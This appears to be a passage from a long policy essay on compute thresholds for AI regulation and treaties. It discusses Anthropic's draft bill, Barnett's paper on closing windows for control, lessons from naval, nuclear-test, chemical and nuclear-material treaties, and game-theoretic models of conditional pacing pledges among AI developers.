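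An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the bill represents the June proposals. But critics quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* found the bill weaker than the framework in other respects, so we can't assume that the company test survived. Sacks's "presumably" suggests that he was inferring the effect on fine-tuning rather than reading it in the text.

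His figure for the leading models is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. The Korean article argues that a line at 10^27 would be enough to regulate the frontier companies, but based on Anthropic's disclosure, that line would exempt most of its recent models, and Anthropic is one of the companies Sacks wants the law to cover. Raising the line is therefore a poor way to spare start-ups, and a company test would do it better.

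Anthropic has not directly answered the objection. According to thezvi, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied to what he saw as the four main criticisms of the draft, none of which was about the compute line. They concerned state laws, the power to block a model, the amount of harm that triggers that power, and whether the company had taken account of the summer's incidents.

Sacks compares the line with the best models of the day, which is sensible for duties meant only for frontier companies. Such a line should rise with the frontier. A ban on dangerous capability is different, because a capability that was dangerous before does not become safe when someone else has a stronger model. A start-up that trains with 10^25 FLOP in 2029 will probably produce a more capable model than anyone could have trained with that much compute in 2026, even if it is further behind the leaders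 of its time.

A model at a given level of capability may become less dangerous if defences improve. Software companies could use stronger models to find and repair the security holes that a weaker model would exploit, and if they did, the line could rise without much added risk. Protection against biological weapons probably improves more slowly, and it is hard to name a comparable defence against loss of control. An agreement might therefore have good reason to raise its line for paperwork and lower its line for prohibited training.

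### Followers who catch up

An exemption also allows weaker developers to keep working while the leaders slow down. Suppose the followers are L months behind and keep their own speed, while the leaders continue at a fraction s of their normal speed. The followers then catch up after L / (1 − s) months. With a six-month lag, catching up takes six months if the leaders stop and a year if they go at half speed.

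Six months is a reasonable starting estimate of how far other AI systems trail the leading ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take about that long to catch up. Xataka put the best open-weight models three to six months behind closed ones. Both figures are rough, and both describe the gap while everyone is developing AI at full speed.

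The main counter-argument is that followers depend on the leaders for some of their progress. They train on the leaders' outputs, read their papers and hire their staff, and it helps simply to know that a method works before spending money on it. If the leaders do less, the followers have less to copy. To put this in the formula, let k be the share of the followers' progress that comes from copying, and suppose that this share slows in step with the leaders. Then

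t = L / ((1 − k)(1 − s))

If half of the followers' progress is copied, catching up takes twice as long, so the six months become a year and the year becomes two years.

Nobody knows the value of k, and in one respect the formula makes the counter-argument look stronger than it is. A follower six months behind still has six months of the leaders' past work to copy, even if the leaders slow down. Copying becomes harder only as the gap closes. The argument is therefore a much better reason to think followers might not overtake the leaders than to think they would not catch up. Followers with their own strong research teams and plenty of chips might overtake them anyway.

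If followers caught up with the leaders, that could be enough to end an agreement, because the leaders would have lost their advantage and would face pressure to resume. A follower that caught up could also publish a model that the agreement's authors would have wanted to keep closed. Open-weight models are a particular problem because no one can take them back once they are released. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which anyone can copy onto an ordinary disk. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a user can run the finished model on a few. A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues would not require anyone to declare.

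Keeping the parameters private solves only part of the problem. During training, developers copy a model onto many chips and save versions of it. Even a company that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival government that it had done so. If the company had shared the model with a small group, the authorities might prevent further spread, but they would find it very hard to verify that nobody had already made another copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

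A line set too low is therefore easier to correct than one set too high. The parties can raise a low line, and developers can then train the models they missed. Lowering a high line prevents further training but does nothing about models already in circulation. This is a strong reason to lower a line before exempt models reach the feared capability, even if the agreement then covers some models unnecessarily.

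### Ways to move the line

The simplest remedy is to lower the strict limit on a fixed schedule, such as threefold every year, so that 10^24 FLOP became about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two. Everyone would know the rule in advance, and nobody would have to renegotiate it. But the drafters would have to choose the rate. If they chose threefold and methods actually improved 60-fold a year, the limit would be 400 times too high after two years. If methods stopped improving, it would be nine times lower than it needed to be. Even a correct schedule could run for only so long, because a threefold yearly cut would lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and the ban would then start where the monitored band starts now.

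An agency could instead revise the line as the evidence changes, and American bills differ a good deal in how much power they would give one. Under the 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. The FRONTIER Act gives a new under secretary of commerce what Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes as narrow rulemaking authority. It sets 180-day deadlines for rules on developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of outside evaluators and substantial modifications of a model, but not for rules on the compute line. Anthropic's draft would give an agency the least power of the three. Hashim calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts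 as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stronger.

There is a reasonable argument for that rigidity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes, criticises the draft for providing almost no rulemaking powers but grants that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit them. A president who disliked a company could abuse them. An official who can move a compute line could lower it to cover an opponent's model or raise it to exempt a friend's. A statute could reduce this danger by letting the agency move the line only within a range, perhaps tenfold in either direction. By the formula, though, better methods would use up a tenfold range in between seven months and two years, and the legislature would have to take up the question again.

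Agencies are also slow, and in 180 days the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 1.7 if methods improve threefold a year, or 7.5 if they improve sixtyfold. Scher and colleagues try to keep international revision fast by limiting how many parties must consent. Their draft agreement would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, and the thresholds could change at any time after the agreement took effect.

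A line set relative to the best model moves automatically. For example, the parties might exempt every run smaller than a tenth of the largest run so far. If the largest run was 10^27 FLOP, everything below 10^26 would be exempt, and if someone later trained with 10^28, the exemption would rise to 10^27. This would answer Sacks, because companies far behind the frontier would stay exempt however much they trained. If the agreement held the frontier still, followers would lose their exemption as they approached it.

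But a relative line does not limit how dangerous an exempt model can be, since each advance by the leaders exempts more powerful models below them. It also depends on one developer's behaviour. A company could raise the exemption for everyone by wasting compute on one enormous, badly designed run, and a secret government run would not count. Measuring the distance from the leaders in capability instead of compute would stop a wasteful run from raising the line, but it would introduce the difficulties of capability tests. A relative line seems suitable for deciding who must file reports, but not for deciding what to ban.

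These remedies all respond to improvements in methods, whereas restricting research would slow those improvements. If restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would take almost nine years instead of two. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett would aim them at research that raises general capabilities.

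These restrictions would be harder to enforce than a limit on training, because research can take place in a notebook or a conversation. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract attention. But researchers could move to a country that does not cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, tracking people will achieve much less. Even if the restrictions worked, they would have a serious drawback, because the state would be deciding which questions scientists may study. They are the only remedy here that addresses the cause of the erosion, but a democratic government would find them the hardest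 to accept.

A more modest option is to have the line lapse after two years unless the parties renew it. They would then have to review the evidence, and a bad number wouldn't bind them for long. However, a company or country that wants no limit would only have to block renewal. It could also buy chips and prepare a large run for the day after the line lapses. Drafters could avoid this by attaching the date to the exemption instead of the limit. An exemption for runs below 10^24 FLOP might end after two years unless inspectors found that such models were still harmless. Disagreement between governments would then bring more runs under the agreement, which could burden small developers.

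### The argument in "The Closing Window"

Barnett's paper is about the drawbacks of delaying these measures. It examines whether governments could still impose the regime that Scher and colleagues propose if they later came to believe that the risks of AI were unacceptable. It does not assume that governments should restrain AI now.

Barnett points out that such a regime works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Better training methods undermine both conditions. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year. A model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train could be trained on those chips in a year if methods became 200 times as efficient. That would take almost five years if efficiency tripled every year, about three if it rose sixfold every year, and less than 16 months if it rose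 sixtyfold. Governments would then have to lower both the hardware exemption and the training limit, and inspectors would have to look for clusters so small that they can hardly find them even now. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip became enough.

Progress in distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, could have the same effect sooner. Someone could then combine many clusters that are each below the exemption line. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A competent developer might disguise the traffic, and a smaller permitted size would make the search for chips more intrusive.

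The need to control small clusters would be most urgent if someone had already trained a dangerous model, because governments would have to prevent people from running it and a few chips would be enough to do so. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, could substantially help to build a model that could, or could be modified to do either. A model that could automate AI research would qualify even if it seemed otherwise harmless. An early agreement would let people go on using existing models freely, whereas a late one might require the authorities to monitor the ordinary use of AI, even in a small office with a rack of chips.

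Barnett judges most of these developments hard to undo. Better methods and the release of a dangerous model are "almost impossible" to reverse, and the spread of chips is difficult to reverse. A later government could, however, change a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Nobody can say exactly when it will be too late, so Barnett recommends acting before there are clear signs.

The argument about reversibility is convincing, and it makes waiting for certainty look unwise. It is less successful in showing how urgent the matter is, because the lack of a visible point of no return would have supported early action five years ago and will support it five years from now, unless that point has passed. The estimates of algorithmic progress might have settled the timing, but in the example above they allow anything from a little over a year to five years. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write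 the treaty whose survival he assesses, so the paper is not independent support for that treaty.

The steps it recommends for now are milder than a ban. They include finding existing chips, building location checks into new ones, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents. Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power in large data centres instead. This would directly affect the people an exemption is supposed to protect. A hobbyist or start-up could still train the same models, but on hardware that someone else owns and inspectors can find. This is probably tolerable for most small developers, since many already rent their chips, but it would give the cloud companies more power over them.

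## What arms-control treaties show about size limits

Nobody has yet enforced an exemption threshold for AI training, so there is no record of how developers and governments would behave around one. The closest evidence comes from a century of arms-control treaties that restrict large or dangerous items and leave smaller ones alone. Four of them, on warships, nuclear tests, toxic chemicals and nuclear material, show how the parties used these exemptions.

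### Warships just under the line

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build battleships. The official text, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), limited the total tonnage of replacement battleships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre.

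The exemption depended on the definition of a "capital ship", which was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had a gun larger than 8 inches. Tonnage meant the weight of the ship ready for sea, but without fuel or spare boiler water. Each navy could build as many smaller warships as it liked, provided they stayed within both limits. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, reports that the negotiators gave up on limiting the number or total tonnage of these ships after a heated dispute. The negotiators took the 10,000-ton and 8-inch figures from Britain's existing Hawkins-class cruisers.

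The large navies then built cruisers up to the limit. *Warships After London* (Pen & Sword, 2020) describes a competition in "treaty cruisers" of the full 10,000 tons with several 8-inch guns, and another in submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty also did not limit. Some of this might have happened anyway, since Britain's rivals would have wanted ships to match the Hawkins class. But the treaty gave designers a reason to use the full tonnage. A navy that chose a 7,000-ton cruiser would have had to send it against 10,000-ton ones, and it could no longer spend the money it saved on more battleships. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the limit by roughly a tenth or more, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check their displacement.

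Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage totals, but the treaty counted a ship as a carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. A smaller one was neither a carrier nor a capital ship, so it counted toward neither total. Japan, which was allowed 81,000 tons of carriers, laid down the Ryujo in 1929 with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. Each such ship would have given Japan extra carrier tonnage equal to about a tenth of its allowance.

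The London treaty of 1930 closed this gap. Its new definition, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covers any ship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The Ryujo was still under construction. Because it would now use up part of the allowance, the Japanese navy added a second hangar so that it could carry more aircraft. The finished ship was top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild it.

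The London treaty also limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan, which the Washington treaty had failed to do. It divided cruisers by the size of their guns and allowed only 18 American, 15 British and 12 Japanese cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Designers immediately began working to the 6.1-inch limit. Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen guns of exactly that size, and the American navy responded with cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns. After Japan left the treaties, it replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch ones.

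New exemptions also covered surface warships of up to 600 tons, and those of up to 2,000 tons if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches and a designed speed of at most 20 knots. The United States built two gunboats of 2,000 tons with four 6-inch guns and a speed of 20 knots. Japan put so much armament on torpedo boats of less than 600 tons that one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934. Building up to the limit did little harm with these small ships, because they had almost no effect on the balance of power. It did a good deal of harm with the 10,000-ton treaty cruisers, which became a main part of every large fleet.

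Other exempt ships mattered because navies could convert them into warships. Japan built submarine tenders that its shipyards could quickly turn into aircraft carriers, and it converted three of them between 1940 and 1942. The Washington negotiators had foreseen a similar problem with merchant ships and forbade peacetime preparations to arm them, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. No comparable rule stopped navies from designing auxiliary ships for later conversion.

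A further treaty in 1936 was meant to keep cruisers and capital ships distinct. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, nobody could begin a capital ship of less than 17,500 tons, or one with main guns under 10 inches, before 1943. This left a range of sizes above the cruisers in which no one could build, so a navy could not call an oversized cruiser a small battleship. The rule was sensible, but Japan had already given notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty and had walked out of the talks.

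### Nuclear tests near 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. The treaty forbids underground weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976 (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974). That limit is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

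The yield limit was the last part of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty to be settled. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that both delegations were instructed to leave the figure blank for their leaders to fill in at the summit. The American arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but before the Soviet side could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the secretary of defence insisted on it. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), who give this account in *The Politics of Verification*, conclude that the Americans probably chose 150 because it would disrupt their own weapons programme least. Outside monitors could have checked compliance with any of the three limits.

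The start date also left room for existing plans. In the 21 months between signature and start, both countries could test new warheads above the coming limit. The American tests in this group were about two to seven times larger than the limit. A director of the Livermore weapons laboratory testified in 1987 that they had supplied enough data for the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles. Afterwards, designers got better at predicting high yields from smaller tests, and more accurate missiles needed less explosive power. The unchanged limit therefore restricted both sides less each year.

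The treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* notes that a peaceful nuclear device uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. Without a second treaty, either country could have called a large weapon test an excavation. The two governments signed one in 1976 with the same 150-kiloton limit on each explosion, and the White House waited for it before asking the Senate to approve either treaty.

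#### Measuring from a distance

Neither country could put instruments beside the other's bombs, so each estimated yields from earthquake sensors. A seismologist first measures the strength of the waves that arrive at many stations and averages them into a magnitude M. The yield q, in kilotons, then follows from

M = A + B × log q + bias correction

where A and B come from past explosions of known size. The American formula rested mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold, old rock under the main Soviet test site carries waves much better, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an equal American one. The bias correction was supposed to remove this difference. It could be large. When the Americans set off an 80-kiloton bomb under an Alaskan island in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

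Besides this systematic error, the estimates had random scatter. In 1974 American experts considered them accurate to a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. If the errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the bias correction is right, the chances are as follows:

- A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons looks illegal half the time.
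- An illegal test of 225 kilotons looks legal about one time in eight.
- Three tests of 225 kilotons all look legal about one time in 500.
- An illegal test of 300 kilotons looks legal one time in 40.

So the method was poor at judging a single test near the limit but quite good at exposing a programme of large violations. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted it for that reason. They also thought one undetected breach would bring little military advantage.

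Both sides knew that a bomb might explode with more force than its designers intended. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, but that either side could ask for consultations about them. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, a 1976 White House memorandum, Brent Scowcroft told American officials to go on testing at design yields up to 150 kilotons, and told the ambassador in Moscow not to commit the United States to any permissible size of breach. Withholding a figure was prudent, because a stated tolerance of 20 kilotons would probably have raised the limit to 170, but it left the two sides with no agreed way to tell a slight breach from a serious one.

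#### Fourteen years of accusations

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the American air force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction but, to be cautious, recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. The smaller correction made it unlikely that a real violation would be missed, but quite likely that a legal test near the limit would look like a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

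The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the Soviet violations as fact. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the apparent violations came from American estimates that did not properly account for geology. The strongest evidence came in 1988 from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that about as many American tests did when analyzed the same way. We would expect this if both countries were testing up to the limit and obeying it.

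Better data would have settled much of this earlier. The original protocol required each side to give the other the true yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, which the other could use to calibrate its formula. But this requirement took effect only when the treaty was ratified. The Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted the yield estimates, and that delay was one reason they stayed poor. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

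Van der Vink and Paine believe the doubts were largely a pretext. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to avoid a complete ban on testing and used arguments over the accuracy of a limit to delay one. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned on nuclear testing, so his account is not neutral, but in 1988 a former Pentagon official said much the same about his colleagues. The Reagan administration insisted on measuring yields with a cable buried near the bomb. In a joint experiment, also in 1988, the cable method put the yield of an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140, the planned yield.

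In June 1990 the two countries agreed on a new protocol that set thresholds below the 150-kiloton limit. If a test's planned yield exceeded 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect the site, and above 50 it could measure the explosion. For the first five years, a country that carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in a year had to let the other side measure two of its largest tests below that level. This would keep the inspectors in practice even if neither country approached the limit. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

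### Chemicals by the kilogram and the tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers many chemicals that can become weapons but that a large civilian industry also uses to make plastics, ink and pesticides. Governments did not want inspectors in every workshop, so the Convention's verification annex sorts chemicals by danger and sets two threshold quantities for most classes. A plant that reaches the lower threshold must appear in its country's declaration, and one that reaches the higher threshold is also open to routine inspection.

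| Class of chemical | Declaration begins at (per year) | Routine inspection begins at (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, chemicals with large civilian uses | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1, which contains nerve agents and mustard gas, has much tighter rules. A country may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment. Even so, it need not declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medical or research purposes, unless the work is on protection against chemical weapons.

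These quantities only determine who files a form and who is inspected. The Convention bans any toxic chemical, in any amount, if its owner intends it as a weapon. The breadth of the ban matters because a list is always incomplete. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, since water companies and factories use it everywhere, yet the Syrian air force plainly violated the Convention when it dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. The parties added the Novichok family of nerve agents to Schedule 1 after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the attack was already illegal when it happened.

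Factories reacted little to the reporting quantities. A plant that used 900 kilograms of a chemical had little reason to worry about crossing the one-tonne line, because doing so only meant paperwork. The treaty left one gap, which was how to count a mixture that contained only a little of a listed chemical. In 2000 the parties agreed to exempt mixtures with 30 per cent or less of the ingredients in Schedule 2 or of the Schedule 3 chemicals. The Convention's serious failures have come from governments that hid weapons programmes or lied about them, and lower reporting quantities for factories would probably not have prevented those failures. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, whether or not the site has been declared, but no government did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

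### Small amounts of nuclear material

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency's model agreement of 1972, known by its document number INFCIRC/153, lets a country ask for an exemption for small amounts. The ceiling for plutonium and enriched uranium together is one kilogram, but the drafters did not count every kilogram equally. Plutonium counts in full. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. If e is the share in enriched uranium, each kilogram counts as

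- e, if e is 20 per cent or more
- 5 × e², if e is less than 20 per cent

A country could therefore exempt about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, 5 kilograms at 20 per cent or 80 kilograms at 5 per cent. The formula permits more of the less enriched uranium because turning it into a bomb would take more work. For comparison, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one weapon. Natural uranium and thorium, which are much further from a weapon, have separate limits of 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes respectively.

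A country has to ask for this exemption, so the agency knows about the material. Exempt material also comes back under safeguards if someone processes or stores it with non-exempt material. The agency required much less of countries that had almost nothing to check. From the early 1970s it offered them a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most of the agreement for any country that kept its material below these ceilings and had none in a nuclear facility. Such a country did not have to send the agency a first inventory and was not inspected. It had to announce a new nuclear plant only six months before nuclear material entered it.

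This spared the agency and dozens of countries without a nuclear industry pointless work. But the agency could not check whether a country met the conditions, because the protocol suspended the reports and inspections that would have shown it. In 2005 the agency's staff called this a weakness in the safeguards system, and the board revised the protocol. Countries that accept the new version must report what nuclear material they have, tell the agency when they decide to build a nuclear facility, and allow inspections. A country that already has or plans such a facility no longer qualifies. The board kept the same limits on quantities, which suggests that those limits were not the problem.

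The revision did not automatically apply to countries that already had the old protocol. The agency had to persuade each one to amend the protocol or give it up, and some had still done neither almost twenty years later. Saudi Arabia signed the old version in June 2005, three months before the revision, and kept it while building a research reactor. It gave the protocol up only at the end of 2024.

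### Lessons for the design of an AI line

If a frontier agreement bans large training runs, its drafters should expect strong developers to train just below the limit. They should therefore set the limit according to what the best model just below it could do. The average exempt model is a poor guide, just as the average small warship of 1922 was a poor guide to the cruisers that followed. The agreement may also need to limit the total computing power used across runs, because a company with enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP could instead carry out a hundred runs just under 10^24, try a different method in each and build on whatever worked. The London treaty addressed a similar problem by limiting total tonnage, and a cap on the share of computing power that a company uses for capabilities research would do so for AI.

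Drafters should also be suspicious of limits that everyone accepts easily. Negotiators set the cruiser limit at the size of ships Britain already had and the test limit at a level that suited American weapon designers. The leading AI companies will probably favour a limit just above their next planned run. A long delay before the limit took effect would make this worse, because companies would hurry to finish their largest runs first. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, people could keep using a model finished in that rush for as long as the ban lasted.

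Measurement errors near the limit would cause disputes even among honest parties. Suppose foreign inspectors estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, and their estimates are only as good as the seismic estimates of 1974. A legal run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would appear to break a limit of 10^24 about one time in four. To keep this risk to one in 40, a developer would have to stop at 5 × 10^23, half of what the agreement allowed. Inspectors could reduce the error by observing a few runs of known size. They should do this from the first day, even if some party has yet to ratify, because the test ban shows how long a dispute can last when calibration is delayed until the parties trust each other. The parties should also agree in advance that an estimate slightly above the limit leads to questions, and that repeated ones lead to an inspection.

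A lower threshold for reporting or inspection helps because it lets inspectors see what is happening before anyone reaches the limit. Several AI proposals have more than one threshold but lack this advantage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could train above 10^23 FLOP and nobody could train above 2.5 × 10^25. Both thresholds determine who may train. The monitored band in Scher and colleagues' draft is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose lower quantities determine who must report. The convention's two quantities are usually a factor of ten apart, while the draft's band spans a factor of 100, so inspectors would see a wide range of models below the banned level.

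The small quantities protocol also shows why a country or company should not be able to exempt itself just by saying that it is small. Cloud companies and owners of large groups of chips could report once a year how much computing power they have and roughly how much of it went to training, and an inspector could follow up an odd figure. This would not require every student to register a model. The agreement should also provide for exemptions to end or change for everyone on the same date, so that nobody can keep the old terms for twenty years.

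A treaty can also lower its limit in stages. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment described how a nuclear test limit might begin at 10 kilotons, which monitors could already check, but the sensor network would be designed for 1 or 2 kilotons. The parties would then lower the limit as they learned what the network could detect. An AI agreement could likewise begin with a ban that inspectors can enforce, while the parties register chips for a stricter one. But dangerous models might appear below the first limit before the parties adopt the second.

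### Where the comparison fails

Weapons of a fixed size did improve, but slowly. A 10,000-ton cruiser or a 150-kiloton bomb did not become much more powerful within a few months. The negotiators of 1922 called aircraft carriers experimental, and by 1941 carriers could do far more than they had expected, but this took most of two decades. The Washington treaty accordingly provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years, and the test ban ran for renewable five-year terms.

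If training methods improve threefold a year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 240-fold in five years and more than 6,500-fold in eight. A compute limit that followed the naval timetable would be useless long before its first review. AI proposals provide for faster revision. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year, and that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. No treaty described here changed its main numerical limit nearly that quickly, and the test ban never changed its limit.

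The other large difference is that anyone who has a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Quantity limits work for chemicals and plutonium because ten kilograms are more dangerous than one, and someone has to make or steal each additional kilogram. Counting copies of a model would not help much. AI chips are more like plutonium, because factories have to make each one and inspectors can count them. The experience of chemical and nuclear inspectors is therefore a better guide to limits on hardware than to limits on models. Even so, the same sixteen chips will be able to train a better model next year, while a kilogram of plutonium will not in itself become easier to turn into a bomb.

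## The order of commitments among developers

The five navies that signed the Washington treaty in 1922 accepted their limits together, so none had to stop building battleships and hope that the others would follow. AI developers have no such treaty, and each has to decide whether to slow down before it knows what its rivals will do. A developer can commit itself in four ways:

- A unilateral commitment binds one developer at once, whatever the others do.
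- A matched commitment takes on a duty that a rival has already accepted.
- A conditional commitment binds only once a stated condition holds, such as enough rivals making the same promise.
- Simultaneous commitments bind all the parties from the same date, usually because they have signed one document.

A developer that commits unilaterally may end up slowing down alone. A conditional commitment removes that risk, but if two firms each promise to slow down once the other has slowed down, neither ever starts. They avoid this deadlock if each promises to slow down once the other has made the same promise. Both then start as soon as the second one signs.

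### When a promise is enough

Suppose that two firms, A and B, can each pace (develop slowly) or race. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing, so it paces. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it races. Neither firm gains by breaking its word if the other keeps its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each firm will pace if it is assured that the other will.

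Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will pace. Pacing is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A does better by pacing when

4p > 2 + p, so p > 2/3

A firm that thinks its rival equally likely to pace or race will therefore race, although both firms would be better off if both paced. If each makes a conditional promise that the other believes, p rises above two-thirds and both pace. A can also pace first, where B can see it, since B's best reply is to pace too. A loses 2 for every month it paces alone and gains 2 for every month both pace, so it breaks even when the joint pacing lasts as long as the time it paced alone.

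If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the leading firm can use its model to build the next one and stay ahead, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 2, though both would get 4 if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A conditional promise is no longer enough, because each firm gains by breaking it once the other keeps it, so someone has to enforce it. Cheating gains a firm 1, so a penalty that is certain to be imposed must be larger than 1. If inspectors catch only a quarter of cheats, the penalty must be larger than 4.

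The firms do have one penalty of their own, since each can resume racing when it catches the other cheating. A cheat gains 1 a month until the other firm finds out and loses 2 a month from then on. Let d be the chance that the race is still open a month later, and n the number of months before discovery. Cheating does not pay if

d^n ≥ 1/3

Cheating has to be discovered within about ten months if the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, and within three if the chance is 30 per cent. The formula probably overstates how well the threat works, because a cheat who is ahead when the race ends could win far more than 5. Still, quick detection can partly replace enforcement by a court.

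Nobody knows which payoffs describe the real companies. Amodei believes that responsible behaviour brings rewards that lead rivals to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a reckless firm loses staff and perhaps customers, so it gains less from racing alone than it seems to. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The mechanism is plausible for publishing a risk report but less so for giving up months of progress, which could be worth far more to a rival than a few good candidates.

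### A pledge that starts when enough firms have signed

With more than two firms, a conditional pledge needs a rule for when enough firms have signed. Counting firms would give a start-up as much weight as OpenAI, so a drafter might instead weight firms by their frontier compute, the computing power available for the most advanced models. The pledge would take effect once its signatories held a set share q of the total. A firm with more than 1 − q of the compute could therefore block the pledge by not signing.

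Suppose six firms, A to F, hold 30, 25, 20, 15, 7 and 3 per cent of frontier compute.

| Share needed | Firms that must sign | Most compute that can stay outside | Example of who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None in particular | 40% | B and D |
| 75% | A | 25% | B |
| 90% | A, B, C and D | 10% | E and F |
| 95% | A, B, C, D and E | 5% | F |

The required share also affects who wants to sign. When racing alone is worth 5, a firm whose signature is essential should sign, because it gets 4 if it does and only 2 if it refuses, since the pledge never starts and everyone keeps racing. Under a 75 per cent threshold, B can refuse and hope to get 5 while the others pace. A high threshold gives the large firms a reason to join, but it does not stop them from cheating afterwards. It also gives each essential firm a veto, which it can use to demand weaker terms.

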